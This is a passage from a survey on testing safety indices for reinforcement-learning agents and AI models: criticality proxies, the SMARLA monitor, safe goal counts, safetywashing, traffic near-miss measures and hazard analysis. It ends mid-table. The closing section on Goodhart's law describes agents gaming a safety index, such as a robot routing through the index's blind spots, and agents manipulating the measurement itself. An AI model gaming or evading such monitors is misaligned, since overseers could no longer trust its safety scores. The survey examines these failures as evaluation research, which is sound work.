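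To link the two measures, the researchers ran 1,000 episodes per agent. At one moment in each, they recorded the proxy and estimated the true criticality for n = 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. They chose half of the moments at random and spread the other half across the range of proxy values, since high values are rare. The random half includes many moments with a low proxy, where a danger could be overlooked.

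They then estimated how true criticality varies at each proxy value and took its 95th percentile, a loss that only one moment in twenty should exceed. The *safety margin* is the largest number of random actions for which this percentile stays within a tolerance the user sets. Suppose the warehouse robot's current proxy value corresponds to the following losses.

| Random actions | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
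|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95th percentile of the loss | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.9 | 2.5 |

The margin is 2 with a tolerance of 0.5 and 4 with a tolerance of 1.0. Three random actions might also stay within the 0.5 tolerance, but nobody measured the effect of three.

The margin tolerates a poor proxy by becoming more cautious. If some moments with a low proxy value are in fact critical, they raise the 95th percentile for all moments with that value, and the margin shrinks. But the margin doesn't limit how bad the remaining 5% can be, which is a serious weakness if they include collisions.

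Grushin and colleagues checked the percentiles on 200 held-out moments per agent. The loss stayed below the 95th percentile in 93% to 100% of cases, depending on the game, the agent and the number of random actions. The method is therefore roughly as reliable as claimed when averaged over all moments. However, the tables don't cover the moments that look most critical, because the researchers discarded the 5% of moments with the highest proxy values, where the data were too sparse.

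### Pong and Beamrider

The experiments used Pong and Beamrider, a game in which the player pilots a ship and shoots at enemies. In Beamrider, a single random action hardly affected the A3C agent's performance unless the proxy was above 5, but sixteen in a row noticeably reduced it even at a proxy value of 1.

The more practical test was whether margins shrink before the agent loses its ship. The table gives average margins over 100 episodes.

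| Agent and tolerance | 4 steps before the loss | 2 steps before | 1 step before | Whole episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APE-X, 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| A3C, 0.5 | 0.82 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 3.09 |
| APE-X, 1.0 | 4.50 | 2.50 | 2.00 | 4.72 |
| A3C, 1.0 | 3.42 | 4.00 | 2.48 | 9.20 |

The A3C agent's margins were well below their usual level four steps before the loss. The APE-X agent's margins were still about normal then and fell only in the last two steps.

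One step before a loss, the A3C agent's proxy was in the highest 5% of all its values, corresponding to the lowest 5% of safety margins, in 47% of cases. For an index unrelated to danger, the figure would be about 5%. Grushin and colleagues conclude that supervising one decision in twenty could prevent almost half of the losses. That is optimistic, because a warning one step ahead may come too late for a person to act. The proxy also missed 53% of the A3C agent's losses and 78% of the APE-X agent's.

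They didn't repeat this test in Pong, where the trained agents rarely lost a point, but Pong exposed other problems. For the A3C agent, true criticality didn't rise steadily with the proxy, which seemed to understate it in the middle of the proxy's range. For the APE-X agent, 32 random actions sometimes did less harm than 16. The agent could fail to recover after the random actions ended and lose a second point, and this was sometimes more likely after 16 random actions than after 32.

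### Where the definition fails

True criticality measures how much the agent's next actions matter, not how much danger it is in. Suppose the warehouse robot earns 10 for finishing its route and loses 100 if it hits somebody. A collision also ends the run, and by then the robot has already received the reward for its route. Assume that when random actions decide the outcome, they lead to a collision half the time.

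| Situation | Return with the policy | Return with random actions | True criticality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody nearby | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Person nearby, and the policy steers clear | 10 | −40 | 50 |
| Too fast to stop before hitting the person | −90 | −90 | 0 |
| The policy is about to drive into a person it could avoid | −90 | −40 | −50 |
| Passing 0.5 m from a person, with no penalty for near misses | 10 | 10 | 0 |

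The third robot is about to hit someone but scores the same as a robot in an empty hall, because no action can change the outcome. The fourth scores lower still, because acting at random would be better. The robot in the last row breaks its distance rule but loses no reward.

A designer can fix the last row by measuring how much random actions increase the cost instead of how much they reduce the reward. That doesn't help with the robot that can no longer stop. A safety critic handles that case better because it predicts the violation itself.

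Grushin and colleagues acknowledge the problem with faulty policies. They expect true criticality to be low when the Beamrider agent loses its ship, because the agent's own actions led to the loss. The proxy can still be high, because the agent has learned strong preferences in similar situations where its policy works. A proxy that tracked true criticality perfectly would presumably have missed many of those losses, so the 47% is better evidence for using the proxy as a warning than for using true criticality as one.

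Three other definitions have been considered, and each has a drawback. Comparing random actions with the best possible policy would exclude the agent's own mistakes, but finding that policy may be impossible in practice. Replacing the agent's action with the one it rates worst relies on the judgement being tested, because an agent that misjudges a situation may also be wrong about which action is worst. The variance of the return under random actions can rank situations in the wrong order. Suppose the agent has 21 actions and the one it chooses earns 100. If the others all earn −100, a random action earns about 190 less than the chosen one on average, and the variance is about 1,814. If the actions instead earn −100, −90 and so on up to 100, a random action earns only 100 less on average, but the variance is about 3,667.

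Random actions are also a poor model of the mistakes trained robots make. *Where Small Mistakes Matter* (Ciftci, Kang and colleagues, 2026) studies robot arms that learn from demonstrations and defines criticality by the worst small error. The researchers keep the robot's policy fixed and train a second program to make the robot fail by adding a small disturbance to each action. A state's score is the extra risk of failure that this disturbance causes.

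When a simulated arm picked up a hammer, the score peaked as the gripper lined up with the handle, just before the grasp. Two measures that use predicted returns, including the gap between the best and the average action, did not flag that phase. This result counts against the kind of proxy that Grushin and colleagues use, but it comes from a single demonstration, and their proxy compares the best action with the worst. The new definition still gives a score of zero when a robot can no longer avoid a crash.

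A proxy's relationship to criticality can even reverse for another kind of agent. *CARL* (2025) reports that the critical states of language-model agents have higher *entropy*, meaning the agent spreads its probability over several actions. By contrast, a wide gap between the best and worst action usually goes with low entropy. A proxy therefore needs retesting with each new kind of agent.

### Predicting violations with SMARLA

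Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues (2023), in *SMARLA*, use observed violations as their ground truth. Their monitor watches a trained agent and predicts whether the current episode will end in a violation. It works in four steps:

1. Divide each of the agent's Q-values by a fixed number d and round up. States with the same results count as one *abstract state*. With d = 5, Q-values of 12 and 8 become 3 and 2, and so do 14 and 6.
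2. List which abstract states the agent has visited so far in the episode.
3. Feed the list to a *random forest*, a large set of decision trees whose averaged predictions give the probability of a violation.
4. Raise the alarm when the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for this probability reaches 50%.

In Cart-Pole, where a cart must balance a pole, rounding reduced 424,962 states to 1,659. The random forest learned from 2,200 episodes of the trained agent, 215 of them unsafe. The researchers then tested the monitor on 1,000 new episodes from each of three tasks.

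| Task | Violation | Violations predicted | False alarms | Average warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-Pole | The cart rolls too far from the centre | 99 of 99 | 11 | 104 steps |
| Mountain-Car | The car crosses the left edge | 132 of 132 | 2 | 74 steps |
| Highway Driving | The car hits another vehicle | 40 of 59 | 46 | 3 steps |

The first two results are excellent, but those tasks are simple and the violations develop slowly. On the motorway, which is closest to a real application, the monitor missed about a third of the collisions, and more than half of its 86 alarms were false. Some warnings came only one step before the collision. Zolfagharian and colleagues suggest that the monitor had too little information. When they added counts of how often the agent visited each abstract state, predictions late in the episode improved and the average warning time grew to four steps, but false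 alarms rose to 67.

Waiting for more certainty reduces false alarms but shortens the warning. In Cart-Pole, using the lower end of the confidence interval removed all 11 false alarms but cut the average warning from 104 to 83 steps. On the motorway, the same change removed only 8 of the 46 false alarms.

These low false-alarm rates would be a bigger problem in use if unsafe episodes were rarer than in the tests. In Cart-Pole, the monitor raised a false alarm in 1.2% of safe episodes, and one episode in ten was unsafe. If only one episode in 10,000 were unsafe, the same rate would produce about 120 false alarms for every unsafe episode.

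SMARLA learns from violations, but its only inputs are the agent's Q-values, which predict reward. In Mountain-Car and Highway Driving, a violation brings a large penalty, and in Cart-Pole it ends a run that would have earned more reward, so the Q-values contain information about danger. If a robot is rewarded only for delivering parcels, its Q-values may be the same whether or not a person is standing in its path. If so, SMARLA treats both situations as one abstract state. Retraining the agent also changes its Q-values, so SMARLA then needs new labelled episodes.

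### Showing return and safety together

A safety score can't show whether a policy is useful. A robot that never leaves its charging station has no collisions, so it would rank first in a table that lists only costs. In Tetteh and Fleming's test, Constrained Policy Optimization had a low average cost, and only its low return showed that this was not a sign of skill.

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (Girstl, Mattick and Mutschler, 2026) counts the training episodes in which the agent reaches the goal and every cost stays within its budget. It uses this *safe goal count* to avoid having to decide how much return would justify a given cost.

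This measure was tested in a simulated maze. The agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and loses 0.01 per step, and each step in a forbidden area adds 1 to the cost. The cost budget is 5, and an episode ends after 1,000 steps if the agent hasn't reached the goal. The table shows four algorithms after 500,000 steps of training in a maze with two rooms. Each figure is the average of the middle half of ten training runs.

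| Algorithm | Final return | Final cost | Goals reached | Safe goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-PID | −10.0 | 0 | 15 | 0 |
| PPO-Lag | 0.7 | 36.7 | 10,034 | 4 |
| SafeDQN | −4.9 | 3.2 | 1,213 | 98 |
| SafeDSR | 0.2 | 2.8 | 3,491 | 2,138 |

TRPO-PID has a perfect cost, but its return of −10 means the agent wandered for 1,000 steps without reaching the goal. PPO-Lag reached the goal far more often than the others but almost always broke the constraint on the way. The safe goal count shows both failures in one column.

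The safe goal count also shows whether an agent is successful and safe in the same run, which averages of return and cost may not show. Suppose a robot reaches its goal in half of its runs, at a cost of 10 each, and stands still in the other half, at no cost. Its success rate is 50% and its average cost is 5, which is within budget, but its safe goal count is zero because no run was both successful and safe.

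The count also has weaknesses. It excludes a run with a cost of 6 as well as one with a cost of 600, and it gives zero both to an agent that stands still and to one that drives around in the forbidden area. It also favours algorithms that learn early and take short routes, since they fit more runs into the same number of steps. Girstl and colleagues therefore also report the share of recent runs that reached the goal safely. In a maze with one room, TRPO-PID ended training at over 80%, compared with about 70% for SafeDSR. With two rooms, only SafeDSR exceeded 60%.

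The researchers developed SafeDSR themselves and tuned it for this work, but they ran most of the competing methods with default settings. The table is therefore better evidence for the measure than for SafeDSR. A useful report would give the return, cost and safe goal rate of each finished policy, along with the safe goal count for training.

### Does the index only restate performance?

Skilled robots tend to collide less, so almost any measure of skill will look like a measure of safety when researchers compare good policies with bad ones. Comparing policies of equal return shows whether an index adds information beyond the return. Suppose four warehouse policies have the following results, where a high index means danger.

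| Policy | Return | Index | Collisions per 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.4 | 30 |
| B | 10 | 0.4 | 5 |
| C | 20 | 0.2 | 12 |
| D | 20 | 0.2 | 2 |

The index adds no information about these four policies beyond their returns. It doesn't distinguish A from B or C from D, although one policy in each pair causes six times as many collisions as the other. It seems to work across all four because the policies with the higher index average 17.5 collisions and the others average 7.

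Researchers can obtain pairs of policies with equal return by saving policies at several points in training and repeating the training with different random seeds. If exact matches are rare, they can compare policies within narrow bands of return, or test whether the index still predicts collisions after adjusting for return. They have to count collisions separately from the index, or the test would compare the index with itself.

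True criticality fails this test as a way to rank policies. An untrained agent that always acts at random has a criticality of zero in every state, because replacing its actions with random ones changes nothing. A skilled agent scores higher because random actions would worsen its performance. Grushin and colleagues don't use criticality this way, but someone who averages it over an episode might.

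*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), the best-known study of this overlap, examined whether safety benchmarks for language models mainly measure general ability. For each of several dozen models, it combined the scores on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score. It then calculated how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched their ranking by capability, where 100% means the same order and −100% the reverse.

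Model capability had a correlation of 82% with scores on ETHICS, a test of moral knowledge, and 81% with scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. The capability tests correlated with one another at only 67.5% on average. A company could therefore raise its scores on these two safety benchmarks just by building a more capable model. On the sycophancy benchmark, which measures whether models repeat a user's preferred answer, the correlation was −67%, so more capable models tended to do worse.

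Ren and colleagues asked the makers of new benchmarks to report how strongly their scores correlate with capability. A high correlation is a useful warning, but it doesn't prove that a benchmark is bad, because skill may prevent some accidents. Nor does a low correlation show that a benchmark measures safety, since random numbers would also correlate weakly with capability.

Later studies found more separation between safety scores and capability. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests how inclined language models are to act unsafely, reports only a weak correlation with general capability. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined four safety benchmarks for language-model agents on up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. Some of these models form natural pairs of the kind needed in the warehouse example, with similar capability but different safety scores. One of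 the benchmarks measures how far agents carry out harmful tasks, where 1 is safest. Nova-Lite scored 0.76 on it and Mistral-Large scored 0.24, a difference that science knowledge doesn't explain, since they scored 42% and 44% on a difficult science test.

The overlap can also depend on how the score is calculated. One of the four benchmarks tests how well a model classifies recorded agent runs as safe or unsafe. The share of safe runs classified correctly had a correlation of only 0.16 with scores on a general knowledge test. Averaging that share with the share of unsafe runs classified correctly raised the correlation to 0.71.

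The benchmark's headline score had a worse fault, because a program that always answers "unsafe" gets 0.69, higher than five of the 21 models with valid results. The idle robot scored well for a similar reason. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) notes that safety tests of language models generally count refusals of harmful questions, though recent work also looks at helpfulness. A model could do well on a count of refusals by refusing everything. A model can also look safe because it is weak. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that GPT-5 may rank below GPT-2 simply because GPT-2 can't produce something as harmful as a weapon design.

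These checks need many policies. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between two of the safety benchmarks across seven models, which looked like a trade-off, but the correlation was 0.02 across 18 models. When they repeatedly drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. Many of the reinforcement-learning comparisons in earlier sections involve fewer than ten algorithms, too few to establish whether a safety index and return are related.

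## How can an index be tested against real hazards?

An index can pass every comparison with the agent's performance and still predict injuries poorly. Testers need records of real harm to check how well it predicts them, but a system safe enough to use produces very few such records.

### What a clean record shows

Suppose the warehouse robot completes n runs without a collision. If each run ends in a collision with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

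(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for small p the bound is roughly 3/n. After 1,000 clean runs, the collision rate could still be as high as 0.3%. The robot would need 300,000 clean runs to support a limit of one collision in 100,000 runs.

Road deaths are rarer still. The United States had 1.26 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 2023, according to *Simulating the Unseen*, a 2025 paper on crash prediction by Li, Cao and colleagues. Showing with 95% confidence that a driving program's death rate is no higher would take about 240 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, each driving 50,000 miles a year, would need about 48 years to cover that distance.

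Like the earlier guarantees from sampled runs, the bound covers only one fixed policy under conditions like those of the test.

Testing the index is harder than testing the robot, because it requires failures for the index to detect. By the rule of three, showing with 95% confidence that the index misses at most 1% of collisions takes 300 collisions, all detected. If one run in 10,000 ends in a collision, collecting them would take about 3 million runs and injure 300 people.

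### When most alarms are false

Most of SMARLA's alarms would be false if unsafe episodes were rare enough, and the same is true of much better alarms. Suppose one episode in 10,000 is hazardous, and an alarm goes off in 99% of hazardous episodes and 1% of safe ones. A million episodes then look like this:

| | Episodes | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous | 100 | 99 |
| Safe | 999,900 | 9,999 |

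Only about 1% of the alarms (99 of 10,098) are correct. On a test set with 100 hazardous and 100 safe episodes, 99% of the alarms would be correct.

Whether this matters depends on what happens after an alarm. Someone reviewing recordings would find 99 of the 100 hazardous episodes by watching 1% of the footage, which is an excellent result. But if each alarm stops the robot, 99 in 100 stops are unnecessary, and the staff will probably learn to override them. For half the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.01%. Confirming a rate that low takes about 30,000 safe episodes without a false alarm.

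### Hard braking and crashes

Because crashes are so rare, traffic researchers count near misses, a practice that began at General Motors in the late 1950s. The measures they use are called *surrogate safety measures*. A surrogate is useful only if it has some stable relationship to crashes. For near-crashes to serve as a surrogate, Guo and colleagues proposed that they should have similar causes to crashes and that the frequencies of the two should be strongly correlated.

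Arora and Li announced a large test of the second condition in *Hard-braking events as indicators of road segment crash risk* (January 2026). The full study, *From Lagging to Leading* (Li, Shahane and colleagues, 2026), is a collaboration between Google Research and three universities and covers about 100,000 road segments in California and 65,000 in Virginia. The crash data come from ten years of police reports, and the braking data come from cars using Android Auto for navigation in September 2025. An event counts as hard braking if the car slows more sharply than a set threshold.

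Hard braking is much more common than crashing, so braking data can cover roads where a crash count would stay at zero for years. The researchers found 18 times as many road segments with hard-braking events as with reported crashes.

To relate the two, they used a regression model of the form

expected crashes = traffic × length × years × exp(β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

where each x is a property of the segment, such as its braking rate, road type, number of lanes or whether it has a ramp, and each β is the coefficient that the model estimates for it. The simplest model for counts, the Poisson model, assumes that their variance equals their mean. Crash counts varied more than that, so the researchers used a *negative binomial* model, which has an extra parameter for the spread.

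The coefficient for braking was positive in both states but more than ten times as large in Virginia. The last row below assumes that the model uses the natural logarithm of the braking rate.

| | Virginia | California |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient for braking | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| Standard error | 0.02 | 0.007 |
| Extra crashes at ten times the braking rate | 70% | 5% |

Both coefficients are clearly above zero, and in both states the average crash rate rose with the braking rate. These results support using braking data to decide which roads to inspect first. But applying Virginia's coefficient in California would overestimate the effect many times over, so the results don't support a single conversion from braking to crashes. Li, Shahane and colleagues suggest that traffic, roads and driving habits may explain the difference.

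The paper's own example shows how weak the link between hard braking and crashes is in California once the model accounts for other features. At a spot near San Francisco where two busy freeways meet, drivers braked hard more than 70 times as often as on the average California freeway, and more than 80 crashes occurred in ten years. With the model's coefficient of 0.02, 70 times as much hard braking is associated with only 9% more crashes. By comparison, the presence of a ramp multiplies the expected crash rate by about 3.5.

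Nearly all the crashes also happened before the braking, which weakens the case for calling braking a "leading" indicator. Li, Shahane and colleagues acknowledge that this limits the result to factors that change slowly, such as road layout. A real forecast would use one year's braking to predict the next year's crashes. A separate journal article, *Evaluating Harsh Braking Events as a Surrogate Measure of Crash Risk* (2026), also concludes that braking data can complement crash records as an early sign of risk.

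### From places to single states

A correlation across road segments can't show which moments of a drive are dangerous. Suppose the warehouse has a narrow aisle and a wide one, and the robot makes 10,000 runs through each.

| | Hard stops | Collisions |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow aisle | 100 | 10 |
| Wide aisle | 10 | 1 |

Hard stops rank the aisles correctly and even give the right ratio between them, but they could still be misleading about individual runs. Suppose the robot collided only when it failed to see somebody and didn't brake. A hard stop would then mean that the safety system had worked, and an index that treated braking as danger would give its best scores to the runs that ended in a collision. To test an index for single states, a tester has to compare states within the same aisle and check what followed each one.

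### Does a short time to collision mean danger?

Time to collision, the time until two road users would touch if they kept their present speeds, scores single moments. Researchers often use 1.5 seconds as the threshold for a serious conflict. Li, Cao and colleagues argue that there is no agreed threshold for danger between roughly 1.0 and 2.5 seconds, because many encounters below 1.5 seconds end safely. The result also depends on the kind of encounter and on how the vehicles are assumed to move. They conclude that such measures can rank encounters by severity but can't give the probability of a crash.

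Salah, Li and Wang (2026) review 56 sources in *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* and reach a compatible view, finding no single measure that is valid for every encounter. The ordinary time to collision suits one car following another, but it can be undefined or misleading when paths cross. Even below 1.5 seconds, its values can differ by about 20% from those of a version that predicts movement in two dimensions. For crossing paths, researchers often measure the *post-encroachment time*, the time between one road user leaving a spot and the next reaching it. It works well for studying a junction afterwards, but it is known too late to warn either road user.

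*Extreme value theory* offers a reply to the complaint about probability. This branch of statistics estimates events more extreme than any on record, such as a flood higher than every past one. A crash is a time to collision of zero, so the method fits a curve to the shortest times on record and extends it to zero. One common version keeps only encounters below a threshold of u seconds and estimates the share of them that end in a crash as

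(1 + ξu/σ)^(−1/ξ)

Here σ describes how widely the values spread beyond the threshold, and ξ describes the shape of the tail. If the bracket is zero or negative, the estimated chance of a crash is zero. The method is attractive because it requires no crash records.

The difficulty is the shape ξ. With u = 1.5 seconds and σ = 0.4, small changes in it have enormous effects.

| Shape ξ | Estimated share of encounters that end in a crash |
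|---|---|
| −0.10 | 1 in 110 |
| −0.20 | 1 in 1,000 |
| −0.25 | 1 in 66,000 |
| −0.30 | none |

Values like these occur in traffic simulations. In *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts Using Machine Learning-Based Microsimulation*, Liu, Prato and Markkula (2026) simulated an hour of traffic five times at each of five junctions in Leeds. At one junction, the fitted shape parameter ranged from −0.42 to −0.04 across the five repeats.

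Their predictions were still good. The simulated drivers followed a model trained on more than 1,000 hours of real traffic. The predicted crash rate fell within the 95% interval for the real rate at all five junctions when the researchers fitted each repeat separately and averaged the results, and at three when they pooled the repeats before fitting. A traditional simulator with rule-based drivers and default settings gave no useful predictions.

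Scoring five out of five is weak evidence for the method, because the junctions had only 17 crashes in total over three years and the intervals are wide. Predicting 1.5 crashes a year for every junction, without using the near misses, would also have scored five out of five. On average, the method's predictions differed from the recorded rate by 0.61 crashes a year, compared with 0.83 for the uniform prediction. The method also identified the junction with the most crashes, so there is some signal, but a convincing test would need far more crashes.

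A study of pedestrians in Dhaka shows how badly the extrapolation can fail. In *Trajectory-based real-time pedestrian crash prediction at intersections*, Anowar, Haque and colleagues (2025) measured post-encroachment times at nine junctions where the police had recorded 36 crashes in five years. With the standard formula, their best-fitting model predicted 388,392 crashes. They explain that people in Dhaka routinely step through small gaps in traffic, so a gap that would signal an emergency elsewhere is normal there. After they adjusted the formula for habitual risk-taking, the model predicted about 41 crashes, but the adjustment depends on a confidence level that they chose themselves and advise others to recalibrate for each location.

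Li, Cao and colleagues object that extreme value theory makes strong assumptions about the tail that are hard to verify. The results from Leeds and Dhaka support this objection. Extending the curve to zero also assumes that crashes are near misses that went slightly further. If drivers in near misses see the danger and brake late, while drivers in crashes never see it, the two kinds of event have different causes, and the first of Guo and colleagues' conditions fails. More data of the same kind wouldn't solve this problem.

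### Learning the order of risk

Another response is to give up on probabilities and learn only which of two moments is more dangerous. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment*, do this with the Bradley–Terry model, which the preference-based methods also used. Nobody has to label the pairs by hand, because they come from three rules:

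- In a recording that leads to a crash or near-crash, a later moment is riskier than an earlier one.
- A moment from such a recording is riskier than a moment from normal driving.
- A moment becomes riskier if one changes a single quantity for the worse, such as by shrinking the gap or raising the closing speed.

The researchers trained a network on 180 dangerous and 129 safe sequences from the 100-Car study, which recorded ordinary drivers in the United States for a year. They then measured how early each method could warn while at least 90% of its warnings were correct. The new score warned 4.3 seconds ahead on average, compared with 2.9 to 3.5 seconds for four existing measures. On crashes from SHRP2, a larger study that was not used in training, the new score warned 6.0 seconds ahead and the best existing measure 2.6.

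An extra three seconds is a long time in traffic, and the gain on a separate dataset makes the result more convincing. But the false-alarm test was easier than real driving, because the safe 100-Car sequences excluded any with braking above 1.5 m/s². They therefore contained no hard but harmless stops, the kind of event that might trigger a false alarm.

Dangerous sequences also outnumbered safe ones in those data. At a threshold that caught 90% of the dangerous sequences, more than 99% of warnings were correct, which implies a false alarm in about 0.7% of safe sequences. If only one sequence in 10,000 were dangerous, about 1% of warnings at the same threshold would be correct.

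Learning the order therefore avoids having to decide what 1.5 seconds means, but whoever uses the score still has to choose a level at which to warn. The right level depends on how common danger is, which the order of the scores doesn't indicate.

### Hazards that the index leaves out

All these tests measure *predictive validity*, or how well an index forecasts the failures in a record. They don't measure *coverage*, the share of relevant hazards that the index can detect. The warehouse index could predict every collision with a person but miss the hazard when a robot blocks a fire exit or knocks a loaded shelf onto the next aisle. If nobody records those events, missing them doesn't lower the index's score.

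Official records also have such gaps. Li, Cao and colleagues note that police reports miss 30% to 40% of crashes that are minor or cause no injury. An index that fits the reports perfectly may still miss the kinds of crash that drivers settle between themselves.

In hazard analysis, the analyst starts from the losses to prevent and works back to the conditions and actions that could cause them, whether or not any have happened yet. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method of the *STPA Handbook* to learned policies. The original method examines each part of a control system, but a neural network has no separate part for a task such as avoiding trees, so *RL-STPA* divides the mission into phases and tests the whole policy in each one.

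The example is a simulated drone that delivers parcels in a forest. The analysis begins with four losses, including injury to a person and damage to the drone. It then lists three hazards: the drone comes too close to an obstacle, fails to reach its destination, or fails to recover from an excessive manoeuvre. For each phase, the analyst asks how an action could lead to a hazard if the agent omits it, takes it when it isn't needed, times it badly, or applies it too weakly or for the wrong length of time. For avoiding obstacles, this produces four unsafe actions. The table below lists them, with an added last column showing whether an index based on distance to obstacles could reveal each one.

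| Unsafe action | Resulting hazard | Visible in a distance index? |
|---|---|---|
| The drone doesn't avoid an obstacle | Too close | Yes |
| It swerves when there is no obstacle | Excessive manoeuvre | No |
| It avoids the obstacle too late | Too close | Yes |
| It avoids the obstacle too weakly | Too close | Yes |

A test on past collisions would be unlikely to reveal an omission like the one in the second row. A drone that swerves violently in open air gets a perfect distance score until it hits the ground.

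Next, the researchers varied the conditions and flew the drone past an obstacle 20 times in each one. When the obstacle was a single tree, the drone succeeded less often as the wind got stronger.

| Wind speed | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 100% |
| 2.25 m/s | 100% |
| 4.5 m/s | 95% |
| 9 m/s | 55% |
| 18 m/s | 40% |

With a cluster of three trees and no wind, the drone's success rate was 90%. Even in the easiest case, with one tree, no wind and 100% success, the drone violated its minimum separation of 0.25 m. The success rate did not reflect this violation because success meant getting past the tree.

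The results of Senczyszyn and colleagues don't support their conclusion that the drone is safe to deploy in conditions close to its training, with winds up to 4.5 m/s. The drone broke its separation rule even without wind, and one failure in 20 flights is compatible with a true failure rate above 20%. The analysis was useful because it uncovered weaknesses that led the researchers to add wind to the training and a penalty for flying too close.

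They also state that their method can't guarantee a complete list of the ways a mission can fail. For example, none of their hazards covers a parcel falling from the drone, though this could injure a person, which is the first loss on their list.

### Testing where the agent is likely to fail

*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues, 2025) presents AMLAS-RL, a method that organises the search for omissions around the whole development process. It has six stages: set the scope, write the safety requirements, plan the training and tests, train the agent, verify it, and deploy it. Each stage must produce evidence for a written argument that the system is safe, and after a failure, the developers return to an earlier stage. A separate team writes the verification plan, which the developers don't see while they build the agent.

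In the worked example, a simulated vehicle delivers goods past an obstacle and eight zones that could damage its load. The developers ran 1,000 trials with random positions, and the vehicle met all three requirements. The verification team repeated the random trials and then added 250 in which the vehicle started close to the obstacle.

| | Requirement | 500 random starts | 250 starts near the obstacle |
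|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that reach the goal | At least 60% | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Average steps in unsafe zones | At most 20 | 15.5 | 23.5 |
| Runs with a collision | At most 10% | 5.4% | 7.6% |

The vehicle failed two requirements when it began from the difficult starts. It still passed the collision requirement, so a team that checked only a collision index would have approved it. Random trials include few difficult starts, so averaging hides the poor results from those starts.

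The example also shows how easily a test can differ from its requirement. The original requirement was that the vehicle must not spend more than 20 steps in an unsafe zone, but the team tested the average, which can be below 20 even when many stays are longer. The success rates are also uncertain, since 60.8% of 500 runs is consistent with a true rate anywhere between about 56% and 65%.

### From the simulator to the world

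Both worked cases took place entirely in simulation, as did most experiments on safe reinforcement learning. Imrie and colleagues argue that a simulator's results count as evidence only if it reproduces the real dynamics, covers the conditions in which the system will work, and gives the agent the same kind of input as the real sensors. They could assume all this in their example because the vehicle existed only in the simulator. They plan to repeat the work with a physical robot.

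The Leeds study shows that a simulator can produce believable near misses and still greatly overstate how often crashes happen. Liu, Prato and Markkula directly counted the crashes among its learned drivers. At one junction there were 27 in five simulated hours, equivalent to 47,304 a year, compared with 2.67 in reality. The researchers suggest that the training data contained too few real crashes for the model to learn how they happen.

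The simulator produced no crashes at three other junctions, but this proves nothing, because even a perfect simulation of a junction with one crash a year would almost never produce one in five hours.

Simulators can also make dangerous combinations too rare because, as Li, Cao and colleagues point out, they usually vary physical conditions independently. Suppose a slippery road, poor visibility and late braking each occur in 1% of drives. A simulator that draws them independently will combine all three in one drive in a million. If heavy rain causes all three, the real figure could be one in a hundred. Running the same simulator for more miles would do little to correct this.

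An index trained on simulated danger may not work on real roads. When Li, Zhong and colleagues trained their risk index only on simulated traffic, it scored about 0.20 out of a perfect 1 on real driving. Adding simulated examples to a small set of real ones raised the score from 0.71 to 0.84, but adding them to a large set of real ones made almost no difference.

Sensors add a further gap between simulation and real use, because a camera can only estimate the positions that a simulator can supply exactly. Liu, Saunier and Bilodeau (2023), in *How Good Are Deep Learning Methods for Automated Road Safety Analysis*, computed times to collision from street video with three tracking programs and compared them with carefully annotated positions. The annotations gave 80 encounters below 1.5 seconds, while the program that came closest gave 966. Part of the error came from parked cars, which seemed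 to move because their estimated positions jittered slightly from frame to frame. Trackers have improved since 2023, but before trusting an index on a working robot, it is still worth computing it both from the robot's own sensors and from accurate measurements of the same scenes.

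## What happens when agents are optimised to score well on the index?

In most tests so far, researchers checked whether an index matched the performance or accidents of an agent that was already trained. If a designer then trains the agent on that index, the agent's behaviour changes, and the earlier results may no longer hold.

Suppose the warehouse index, where high means danger, is accurate everywhere except beside the ends of the shelves, where the sensors can't detect people. A robot that learned only to deliver parcels spends 1% of its steps there, so the index does well in tests. The designer now subtracts the index from the reward. In the open aisles, the robot has to slow down or go round people to avoid the penalty. At the shelf ends, the index reads zero, so the robot can drive past people at full speed without a penalty, and training shifts its routes towards the shelf ends.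 If it then spends 30% of its steps there, its average index score falls, but the index is unreliable thirty times as often as in the tests.

### Goodhart's law

The usual name for this effect is *Goodhart's law*: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, trace it to a remark by Charles Goodhart on monetary economics, which Keith Hoskin reworded and Marilyn Strathern made popular. David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant later distinguished four mechanisms, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) also describes:

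- *Regressional*: the index contains some error, so the policy with the best score probably owes part of it to a lucky error.
- *Extremal*: optimisation leads to states outside the range where the index tracked safety.
- *Causal*: the index and the goal go together only because they share a cause. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answers that are long because they are informative. Selecting for length then gives longer answers that are no better.
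- *Adversarial*: the agent manipulates the measurement itself.

The shelf ends are mainly an extremal case. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) illustrates the arithmetic with three answers that a language model might give. Each answer's score is 60% true acceptability and 40% an irrelevant feature, and the third answer happens to do very well on the irrelevant feature.

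| | How often the model gives it | True acceptability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
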